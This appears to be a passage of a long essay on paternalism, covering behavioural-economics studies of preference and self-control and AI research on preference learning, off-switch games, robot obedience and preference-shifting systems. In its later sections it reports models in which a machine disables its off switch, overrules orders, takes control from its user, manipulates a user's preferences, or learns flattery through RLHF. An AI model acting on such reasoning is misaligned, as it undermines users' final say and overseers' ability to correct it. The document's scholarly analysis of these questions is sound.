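Dominance favours the first gamble, because both offer a 20% chance of €30 but the first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. In the last column, however, someone who took the first gamble gets nothing and sees that she could have had €30. A person who hates that kind of regret might deliberately take the second.

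Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and changing her choices to fit it, and intentional if she ended up without endorsing the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit either description were intentional. Dominance was the only rule for which mistakes were about as common as intentional violations.

Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from whom each team counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise only if they had selected a rule at the start. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own data in the same way, the share of violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule (from 73% to 43% for transitivity). Leaving out people who never wanted a rule makes violations look more like mistakes.

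But Herweg and colleagues' own count is biased the other way. It treats a participant as an intentional violator if she never selects a rule, breaks it, and then clicks through the review without changing anything, though she may only be bored. Participants changed their minds about the rule during the review in only 29% of the cases counted as intentional.

A person's revision is more likely to express a reconsidered preference if she refuses other revisions that the experimenter seems to want. The evidence would be stronger if, weeks later, she applied the revised preference to new choices without anyone pointing out a conflict. The improvement by the end of Benjamin and colleagues' second session doesn't test this, because that session included another round of prompting.

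Revisions that pass such tests support Thaler and Sunstein's claim that people make errors by their own standards. They also support Grill, who can treat a wish to follow transitivity as a preference the person already has. Violations that people knowingly stand by support Sugden. But even when someone sincerely wants to be consistent, an official can't tell from that what to choose for her. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants decided for themselves which of their choices to change.

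### Signing up to be restricted

People can also judge their own behaviour by restricting it in advance, as a psychiatric patient does with a self-binding directive. Economists have studied commitment contracts, which penalise a person for missing a target but pay her nothing extra for meeting it. Someone who expected to do what she wanted anyway would seem to have no reason to sign one, so signing looks like proof that she truly prefers to meet the target and fears she will give in to temptation.

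*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. Many participants signed contracts to go more often, and the contracts significantly increased their exercise. But about half of the people who signed these contracts also signed contracts to go less often.

It is hard to think of a settled preference that both contracts would serve. If everyone had decided on each contract by tossing a coin, about half of those who signed the first would also have signed the second. Participants presumably gave their choices more thought, but Carrera and colleagues attribute some of the demand for the contracts to noise in how people valued them, and some to mistaken beliefs.

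They also gave some participants information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency over time. This lowered demand for the contracts, though it should have raised demand if the contracts mainly attracted people who knew they would be tempted to skip the gym. Overconfidence could explain the result. Suppose a woman would lose $40 by missing her target, and thinks the extra push is worth $10. She signs if she believes she has a 10% chance of missing, because the expected penalty is $4. If she then learns that the chance is 50%, the expected penalty rises to $20 and she declines.

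In Carrera and colleagues' model, offering the contracts left people worse off overall. Paying a fixed amount per visit would have achieved the same average increase in exercise more efficiently.

These findings weaken an argument on each side of the earlier debate. Sugden preferred counting how many gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts to asking people about self-control, but the people who want a restriction may not be the ones who need it. A planner also can't assume that a signature expresses the signer's true preference. The signature is better evidence if she renews the agreement after learning its drawbacks, as Jessica did with her psychiatric treatment plan.

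### What people want from social media

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave people a way to restrict their phone use without risking money. Their experiment had 1,933 participants and ran in three-week periods (The Hamilton Project, *Digital addiction*, 2026). Some participants got a tool for setting their own daily time limits on each app, and they usually couldn't override those limits immediately. The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use during one period.

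People with the tool for setting limits used social media substantially less. This is evidence of a self-control problem, because someone who is content with her evening's scrolling has little reason to block it in advance. People also continued to use social media less after the payments for cutting back ended, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Using a model fitted to the results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They also find that people are only partly aware of these problems, so some may set limits that are too loose by their own standards.

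The gym study is a reason for caution here. Participants in the screen-time study could commit to less scrolling but not to more, so nobody knows how many would have accepted both. But they chose limits that reduced their use, which is more than signing a contract. According to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*, the limits and payments also narrowed the gap between people's actual screen time and the amount they called ideal.

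The 31% estimate also depends on giving a person's plans more authority than the choices she makes while scrolling, which Sugden would reject. Even if her plans should take priority, the estimate is an average and doesn't identify which hours online she would rather have spent differently. A compulsory cap might therefore take away the hours she enjoyed most.

Allcott and colleagues (2026) concluded that policymakers should consider measures that help users act on their own long-run preferences. The limit tool does this without requiring officials to know what those preferences are. Governments and courts can also act on companies instead of users. Brookings (2026) reports that Meta and Google were found liable in *K.G.M. v. Meta* in March 2026 for deliberately designing addictive platforms. Making a company change its design overrules the company without necessarily overruling its users.

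A company could, for example, change how it ranks posts. Many platforms rank them by engagement, meaning the clicks, likes and replies they expect each post to get. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a newest-first feed and asked users what they thought of the posts. The engagement ranking favoured emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they didn't prefer the political posts that the ranking selected.

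A later study of the same platform, now called X, had a similar result (described in Stanford University, 2026). Users were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with, so the feed moved away from what they said they valued.

A user who writes an angry reply is choosing to reply, but she may never have considered that she will now see more posts like the one that annoyed her. If so, she hasn't made a choice about her feed that conflicts with what she prefers, and a company that stops ranking posts by engagement doesn't overrule one. That makes the change easier to justify than hiding Ruth's cigarettes, since Ruth knows what she is choosing when she lights one.

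Users may not lose much enjoyment either. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports a field test of three feeds. One ranked posts by engagement, one showed the newest posts first, and one gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very often. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people still enjoyed the platform. If that holds more widely, changing feeds this way would be like banning trans fats, which took away little that diners wanted.

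When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the selection became less angry and partisan, but it also risked reinforcing echo chambers, in which people mostly see their own side's views. In a summary for CloudResearch, they caution that they had only twenty posts per user to work with, ten of which the engagement ranking had picked, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents. Ratings of individual posts also can't reveal a user's higher-order desires. She might give nearly every opposing post a low score and still want to be someone who listens to the other side.

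### Whose preferences interveners follow

Someone who restricts another person's choices may sincerely believe he is serving her preferences when he is following his own. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied this by letting some participants, called Choice Architects, decide which options other participants could choose from. The options were payments at different dates. The architects could give advice, but they often removed the impatient options instead, believing this would benefit the choosers.

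In *Projective Paternalism*, a 2019 version of the paper, Ambuehl and colleagues consider three explanations. Imagine that Tom decides whether Ruth may take $10 today instead of $15 next month:

- If he acts like a correctly informed planner, he removes the $10 only if taking it would be a mistake by Ruth's own standards.
- If he projects his own mistakes onto her, he removes it because he would be tempted himself and wishes he could resist.
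- If he projects his ideals, he removes it because he aspires to be patient and wants Ruth to live up to the same standard.

The last explanation fitted the architects' behaviour best. They removed impatient options even when all the payments were some way off. With no immediate money to tempt the chooser, the usual argument for protecting her doesn't apply. The restrictions people imposed in the laboratory also predicted which real paternalistic policies they supported.

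*Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) tests whether architects use their own ideals only because they don't know what the choosers want, by telling some architects the other person's preference. It reports that these architects used this information when deciding which option to impose, but relied on their own preference to a similar extent. They were also more likely to impose an option because it was risk-free.

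This makes Tom's confidence poor evidence of what Ruth prefers. It also gives some support to Thoma's suspicion that when people's preferences don't settle a question, analysts answer it with their own values. It doesn't refute preference-based justifications, since Tom may be right about Ruth for the wrong reason.

Better information about Ruth would help, but Tom may also need a check on himself. Before removing an option, he could write down what he expects her to say when she reviews her choice, then ask her. If he would remove the option whatever she said, he isn't relying on her preferences and should justify removing it some other way.

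## Machines that learn preferences and must decide when to defer

Tom can ask Ruth about her choice before he takes the $10 away, but the designer of a shopping assistant or a self-driving car has to decide in advance how it will treat people he will never meet. The machine will have a person's latest instruction, a record of what she has done, and perhaps some of what she has said. When the record suggests that she wants something other than what she just asked for, the machine must either defer to the instruction or act on its own estimate of what she wants.

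Researchers have modelled both how to estimate a person's preferences and when to defer to her. Their models leave out most of what makes people complicated, but anyone who builds one has to write down assumptions that officials and friends usually leave unstated.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, that would make sense of it. Since nobody chooses perfectly, most versions allow for random error. In the standard noisy-rationality model, the probability that a person picks option *c* is

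P(*c*) ∝ exp(β*U*(*c*)),

where *U*(*c*) is the option's expected value to her and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Take a diner for whom fruit is worth one unit more than cake. If β = 0, she picks at random and takes the fruit half the time. If β = 1 she takes it 73% of the time, and if β = 3, 95%.

A machine runs this calculation backwards. If it observes her taking the fruit 73% of the time and assumes β = 1, it infers that fruit is worth one unit more to her. If it assumes β = 0.5, it infers a difference of two units. Her choices alone don't distinguish a mild preference that she follows reliably from a strong one that she follows carelessly.

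Either assumption implies that she prefers the option she picks most often. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) object that this fails for someone like Ruth, who smokes every day and wishes she didn't. A model could predict her next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what she values. They therefore model two kinds of systematic error, false beliefs and a bias towards the present.

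They modeled the bias as hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *d*. Suppose a walker passes a donut shop after three steps and reaches a vegetarian café after five. The donut gives her 6 units of value at once. The café gives her 2 on arrival and 10 one step later, when she feels better for having eaten there. At the start, the donut is worth 6/4 = 1.5 to her and the café 2/6 + 10/7 ≈ 1.76, so she sets out for the café. At the shop door, the donut is worth 6 and the café only 2/3 + 10/4 ≈ 3.17, so she goes in.

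Evans and colleagues call a walker naive if she doesn't foresee this and sophisticated if she does. A sophisticated walker may take a longer route that avoids the shop. If the detour adds one step, the café is still worth 2/7 + 10/8 ≈ 1.54 to her at the start, slightly more than the donut. The detour is a small act of self-binding, and an observer learns more about her preferences from it than from her lunch.

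The algorithm evaluates many combinations of values, beliefs and biases, and calculates how probable each is given the route. In one test, an agent on a map ate at a donut store twice and at the café once, taking the long way round to the café. A model without present bias inferred that the agent preferred donuts. A model that included present bias gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed that it did.

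This support is weaker than it sounds, because the judges were almost evenly split and 50% falls within the reported margin of error of seven points. In another experiment, people who had watched the agent go to the café twice tended to explain a stop for donuts as giving in to temptation. A different group, who hadn't seen those trips, more often suggested that the agent had a false belief or liked that donut store. People seem to see weakness of will only once they think they know what someone really wants. The judges' opinions also can show only that the algorithm makes the same guesses as people, not that it is right, and Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard.

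*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who must choose between two actions without knowing the facts, and whose preferences are how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other. It proves that these preferences are easier to identify when the decision is more uncertain. For example, almost every parent would send a child to school at 36.8°C and keep the child home at 40°C, but a parent's choice at a borderline temperature reveals how much she minds a needless day off compared with sending a sick child to school.

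### Opposite preferences behind the same behaviour

Evans and colleagues chose which biases to include. A more ambitious goal is a machine that learns both people's preferences and their biases from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this can't be done without further assumptions.

They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns what she wants into what she does and contains all her rationality and biases. Her behaviour is then *p*(*R*). The machine gets every advantage, since it already knows exactly what she would do in any situation. The trouble is that many different pairs produce the same behaviour. For Ruth, they include these:

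| What Ruth wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does | She always does what she wants most |
| To do anything except what she does | She always does what she wants least |
| Nothing at all | She follows a fixed script |
| Mainly to quit | She plans sensibly but gives in to cravings |

Most people would choose the last of the four accounts, but observing Ruth further can't favour it, because all four make the same predictions about everything she would ever do, including her smoking.

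Scientists usually break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any program that describes Ruth's wants and her planning must contain enough information to generate her behaviour. A program with that information needs only another line or two to produce any of the first three accounts, so they are about as short as an account can be. The last account is longer because it must also specify how strong each of her biases is.

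Simplicity doesn't even rule out the opposite of the right answer. Suppose we start with the true pair, reverse everything Ruth wants, and also reverse her planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever preferences it is given. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer. A machine that served the reversed preferences would do all it could to bring about the opposite of what Ruth wants.

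In another of their examples, a woman playing poker holds a full house and must call or fold. Her opponent can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and be going by the odds, or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These aims are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. An observer could tell them apart by looking at how she reached her decision, but only if the observer already knew what the parts of her reasoning stood for.

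The proof is less complete than the title suggests. It assumes a reasonable programming language, which nobody has defined precisely. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct account is more complicated than the absurd ones, and support this by describing how intricate and variable human judgements of rationality are. But the more damaging point, about opposite preferences, doesn't depend on that conjecture.

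It also applies to what Ruth says. Telling a friend "I want to quit" is also behaviour, and a perfectly perverse planner would produce it too. To learn anything from her statement, the machine has to assume that people generally mean what they say. That is an excellent assumption, but the machine couldn't have learned it from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions, and argue that humans must share many of them, since people often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

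The result therefore shows that anyone who claims to have found Ruth's true preferences has added an assumption to the data. Hausman added one when he concluded from Joe's regrets that Joe cared more about health than sweets, and so did the economists who removed loss aversion from a patient's answers. The result does not support the view that Ruth has no true preferences.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest a more principled assumption, called resource rationality. On this view, people make sensible use of limited time, attention and memory, and their habits and rules of thumb are ways of saving effort. A machine using this assumption would give more weight to decisions that someone had thought about for longer. The assumption rules out the perverse planner, since nobody saves effort by aiming at what she least wants. But Armstrong and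 Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply. Sugden would also object to favouring deliberation over impulse, as the assumption does.

The noisy-rationality model is still used despite criticism. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, it underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that score highly. If the judges consistently prefer flattering answers, the reward model treats this as what they value, not as a mistake.

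### The off-switch game

A machine that might be wrong about someone's preferences has a reason to let her stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine that is uncertain of its plan's value to a person. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while she decides whether to switch the machine off.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Carrying it out at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If she knows which case she is in and never errs, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth

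0.6(1 − *e*)(10) − 0.4*e*(10) = 6 − 10*e*.

The machine should defer if 6 − 10*e* is greater than 2, which means *e* is below 0.4. So it can be worth asking her even if she is quite unreliable.

The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the plan is bad. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the machine thinks the plan is more likely good than bad, it should defer exactly when the person is less likely to err than it is. If its confidence rises to 95%, the threshold for her error rate falls to 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person is perfectly rational. They also prove that a machine certain of her preferences has no reason to wait for her if she is less than perfectly rational. Their example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off.

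The fixed error rate is my simplification. In their model, the person is noisily rational and errs less when more is at stake. She allows a plan worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a higher β now means more error. With β = 5, she errs 12% of the time when the plan is worth 10 or −10, but 45% of the time when it is worth 1 or −1. If the plan has a 0.6 probability of being good, the machine should consult her when the stakes are 10 and go ahead without asking when they are 1.

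For cases where the machine's belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a formula for the advantage of waiting:

Δ = σ²*E* − |μ|*C*.

*E* is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the plan as its value to her rises, and *C* is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. Uncertainty makes waiting more attractive, as long as her decisions track what is good for her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of belief and error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

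Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a machine's uncertainty about what someone wants makes it less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more options to choose from. A designer could make the machine as uncertain as possible so that it always defers, but it would then have no basis for choosing which plan to propose.

In this game, the person's decision matters only as evidence of what she prefers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the machine could get the same evidence elsewhere, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather the evidence and then decide for itself. The machine therefore doesn't respect what Enoch calls sovereignty, the person's claim to the final say.

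A designer could add such respect by subtracting a penalty when the machine acts without her permission. If the penalty is 1, acting at once in the first example is worth 2 − 1 = 1, and waiting is better as long as *e* is below 0.5. Unlike uncertainty, this reason to defer doesn't weaken as the machine learns more. It corresponds to Grill's view that a choice deserves some respect even when it goes against the chooser's preferences, and it raises the same question of how much weight that respect should get.

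### What obedience costs

The off switch only lets a person stop a plan. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider a person who gives a robot an order at every step. They compare a robot that always obeys with one that estimates her preferences from her orders so far, then takes the action that best fits that estimate.

If the second robot's model of her is correct, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one, because it could always copy her order. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot is blindly obedient only if the person is perfectly rational. If someone orders the meal she would like best four times out of five and otherwise taps the wrong button, the obedient robot brings the right meal 80% of the time. With enough experience, the other robot gets close to 100% by disobeying one order in five.

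The less rational a person is, the more a robot can eventually help her by overruling her orders. But it also takes the robot longer to learn what she wants, because her orders are poorer evidence of it. A robot should therefore be cautious about disobeying the people whose orders seem to need the most correction.

These results depend on the robot's model being right. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots too few features to describe the person's preferences and others too many. Robots with too few features obeyed too little and could do worse than if they had followed every order. Robots with too many obeyed too much but still outperformed the robot that always obeyed.

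Suppose, for example, that the anaemic vegetarian has a lunch assistant whose model of her preferences includes taste, price and health but not animal welfare. She keeps ordering hummus, although beef would be better for her health. Nothing in the model explains this, so the assistant treats her orders as errors, when they in fact reflect what matters most to her, and brings her beef. A human helper can make the same mistake, but he is more likely to listen to her explanation and understand it.

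Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to check whether its model of a person's preferences is missing features. The robot first obeys for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation, and calculates how often an estimate based on a single order would have led it to follow that order. With all the right features, it should nearly always have done so, and if the rate is much lower, something is probably missing and the robot goes on obeying. In the simulation, this check recovered much of the value lost by robots whose models lacked features. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

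Armstrong and Mindermann draw a darker conclusion from the same argument, that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. The mathematics allows this because it includes no penalty for disobeying her except when the robot is wrong. They note that their model doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the earlier models' assumption that everyone can see the whole situation. Without that assumption, even a perfectly rational person may press the switch only because she lacks a fact the machine has. The natural remedy is to tell her the fact, as one would shout to the man on the bridge, but that works only if the machine can explain itself and has no reason to mislead her. Researchers are also developing tests of when a robot should refuse, such as the one in *When Robots Say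 No* (2025).

### Systems that change the preferences they serve

So far, the person's preferences have stayed fixed while the machine learned about them. But a machine can also change her preferences to match its estimate. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food.

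Up to this point, Alice's case resembles a self-binding directive. Carroll and colleagues then add that the assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, feels no guilt and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request would have been horrified.

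To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change along with the rest of the situation. In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would hate to see them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and after that each one scores +100. If the system adds up how Bob feels at each step, showing him conspiracy theories for *n* steps scores 100(*n* − 2). When *n* is at least 3, this is better than leaving him alone.

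A system that planned less far ahead would not endanger Bob, because its plans would never reach the profitable steps. But it would still serve clickbait, which pleases someone now and disappoints her later, because its planning would not account for the disappointment. Changing how far ahead a system plans therefore replaces one kind of bad influence with another.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight aims that a designer might give such a system:

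| The system maximises value as judged by | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It changes her early into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | It may use any influence she ends up approving of |
| The person at the start | It holds her to old views, or pushes her into a life she comes to hate |
| The person she would have become without it | It can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
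| The person at each moment, without altering how she develops | It can often do nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | It favours things like clickbait |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Every version of her that it could bring about, none of whom may end up worse off than if it did nothing | It can often do nothing |

Most of these aims are familiar positions in new notation. The second is the "thank you" theory of psychiatric coercion, the third gives authority to the earlier self, and the seventh includes the error-free preferences of Thaler and Sunstein. Pettigrew's test, which averages over a person's selves, isn't on the list, but it has the same weakness as several listed aims, which is that a large enough change in her values can justify itself.

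The third aim can harm a person, though it looks safest because a system that ignores his later preferences seems to gain nothing by changing them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system built to fulfil that ambition pushes him into a poet's life and keeps pushing after he finds he can't stand it.

They also show that we can't identify good influence from the mathematics alone. If we relabel Bob's example so that the system introduces him to something worthwhile that he dislikes at first, the numbers stay the same but the influence may seem welcome. A designer has to judge whether the influence is good, as parents do when they make a child practise the piano.

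Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to the first aim, since each click records what the user wants at that moment. But users of Twitter's engagement-based feed didn't prefer the political posts it selected. Training chatbots on human comparisons comes closer to the second aim, because people judge an answer after reading it. That rewards a chatbot for persuading them that the answer was good, whether by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

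### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that systems people use every day will shape what they want. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. They also cite a study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American election followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being.

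Kanwal and Tran therefore propose to limit influence rather than forbid it. They describe preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through practical goals to identity and lasting values. A system should try to improve a person's well-being, but only in ways that meet five constraints:

- *Inner coherence.* It doesn't set her layers of preference against one another beyond some tolerable amount.
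- *Reflective endorsement.* Looking back at the end, she doesn't strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- *Bounded influence.* Her preferences don't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity.* Her factual errors, where they affect what she wants, don't get worse.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

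If reflective endorsement were the only condition, what happened to Alice would be acceptable, because the assistant has already changed the person who looks back on it. Epistemic integrity gives her some protection if soothing her worries meant misleading her about her health. Otherwise she is protected only by bounded influence, which depends on numbers and a baseline that Kanwal and Tran leave open. They suggest that a tutoring system, for instance, might take a human tutor as its baseline, since tutoring is useless if it doesn't change the student.

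Their formula for bounded influence also has a gap, because it compares a person's average expected preferences with and without the system. A news feed that is equally likely to push a moderate user far to the left or far to the right would pass, since her average position stays the same, even though the feed is certain to change her a great deal. Averaging the distance she moves in each possible future would close the gap.

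Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch, with no experiments to support it. Its main advantage over the eight aims is that no single version of the person has to judge everything. An influence she approves of afterwards can still fail because it was too fast or relied on a falsehood.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give three main reasons for rejecting the idea that an AI system serves a person well by satisfying her preferences as fully as possible.

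Preferences may be incomplete. Someone choosing between staying poor in a democracy and moving to a richer country without political freedom might be unable to rank the two. A utility function assigns every option a number, so one option must score higher or both must score the same. A machine that used one would give her a definite answer where she has none, which is an instance of Thoma's precision fallacy.

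Preferences also record only that someone ranks one option above another, not why. The vegetarian's orders show that she prefers hummus to beef, but an assistant would need to know her reason to predict what she would think of a leather bag. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling choice in three stages, in which a person evaluates options by separate standards such as health or honesty, weighs those standards against each other where she can, and then decides. They think large language models could help, because these models have learned from human writing how people use such concepts.

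Finally, people construct preferences in particular situations and revise them, so a machine that tries to satisfy those preferences has no fixed target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a machine should instead meet the standards of its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means behaving as a good assistant would. They argue that everyone with a stake should help to settle those standards.

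A good assistant does what her employer wants, so her role still depends on his preferences, but it also sets rules for how she treats them. A good human assistant who thinks an order is a mistake says so and then usually carries it out. She doesn't quietly replace it with a better one, and she doesn't try to change her employer's tastes to make him easier to please. These rules hold even when she is right about what he wants, so they can protect his final say in a way that an estimate of his preferences can't. But other people set these rules, and a user who never agreed to them may find them as paternalistic as any nudge.

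Koralus (2025) worries in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that AI will turn nudging into "autocomplete for life". A canteen manager influences one meal, but an assistant that frames most of a person's decisions could leave her with few priorities of her own. Koralus would have assistants ask questions that help people think for themselves. But he also argues that strong framing effects are rarer than popular books suggest and tend to shrink with experience. If so, the danger must come mainly from how many decisions an assistant influences and how much it has learned about its user. Asking questions doesn't remove that danger, because whoever picks the questions also directs the user's attention.

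Developers write guidelines for their systems' behaviour, called model specifications, and use training methods in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, observe that these tools have so far been used mostly to prevent harm. They want developers to use the tools to help people flourish as well.

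Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that this could become paternalism. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to align their actions with their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces the goals. Some people may want a system that simply follows instructions, and they should be able to have one.

When Alice asked her assistant to refuse unhealthy orders, she gave it permission to object if she later asks for a fast-food burger. It can remind her what she said and why, or suggest that she wait ten minutes. But she is competent and, unlike Ulysses when he hears the Sirens, has not lost her power to decide. If she still wants the burger after the reminder, the assistant should order it. It should also leave her original reasons unchanged so that she can return to them tomorrow.
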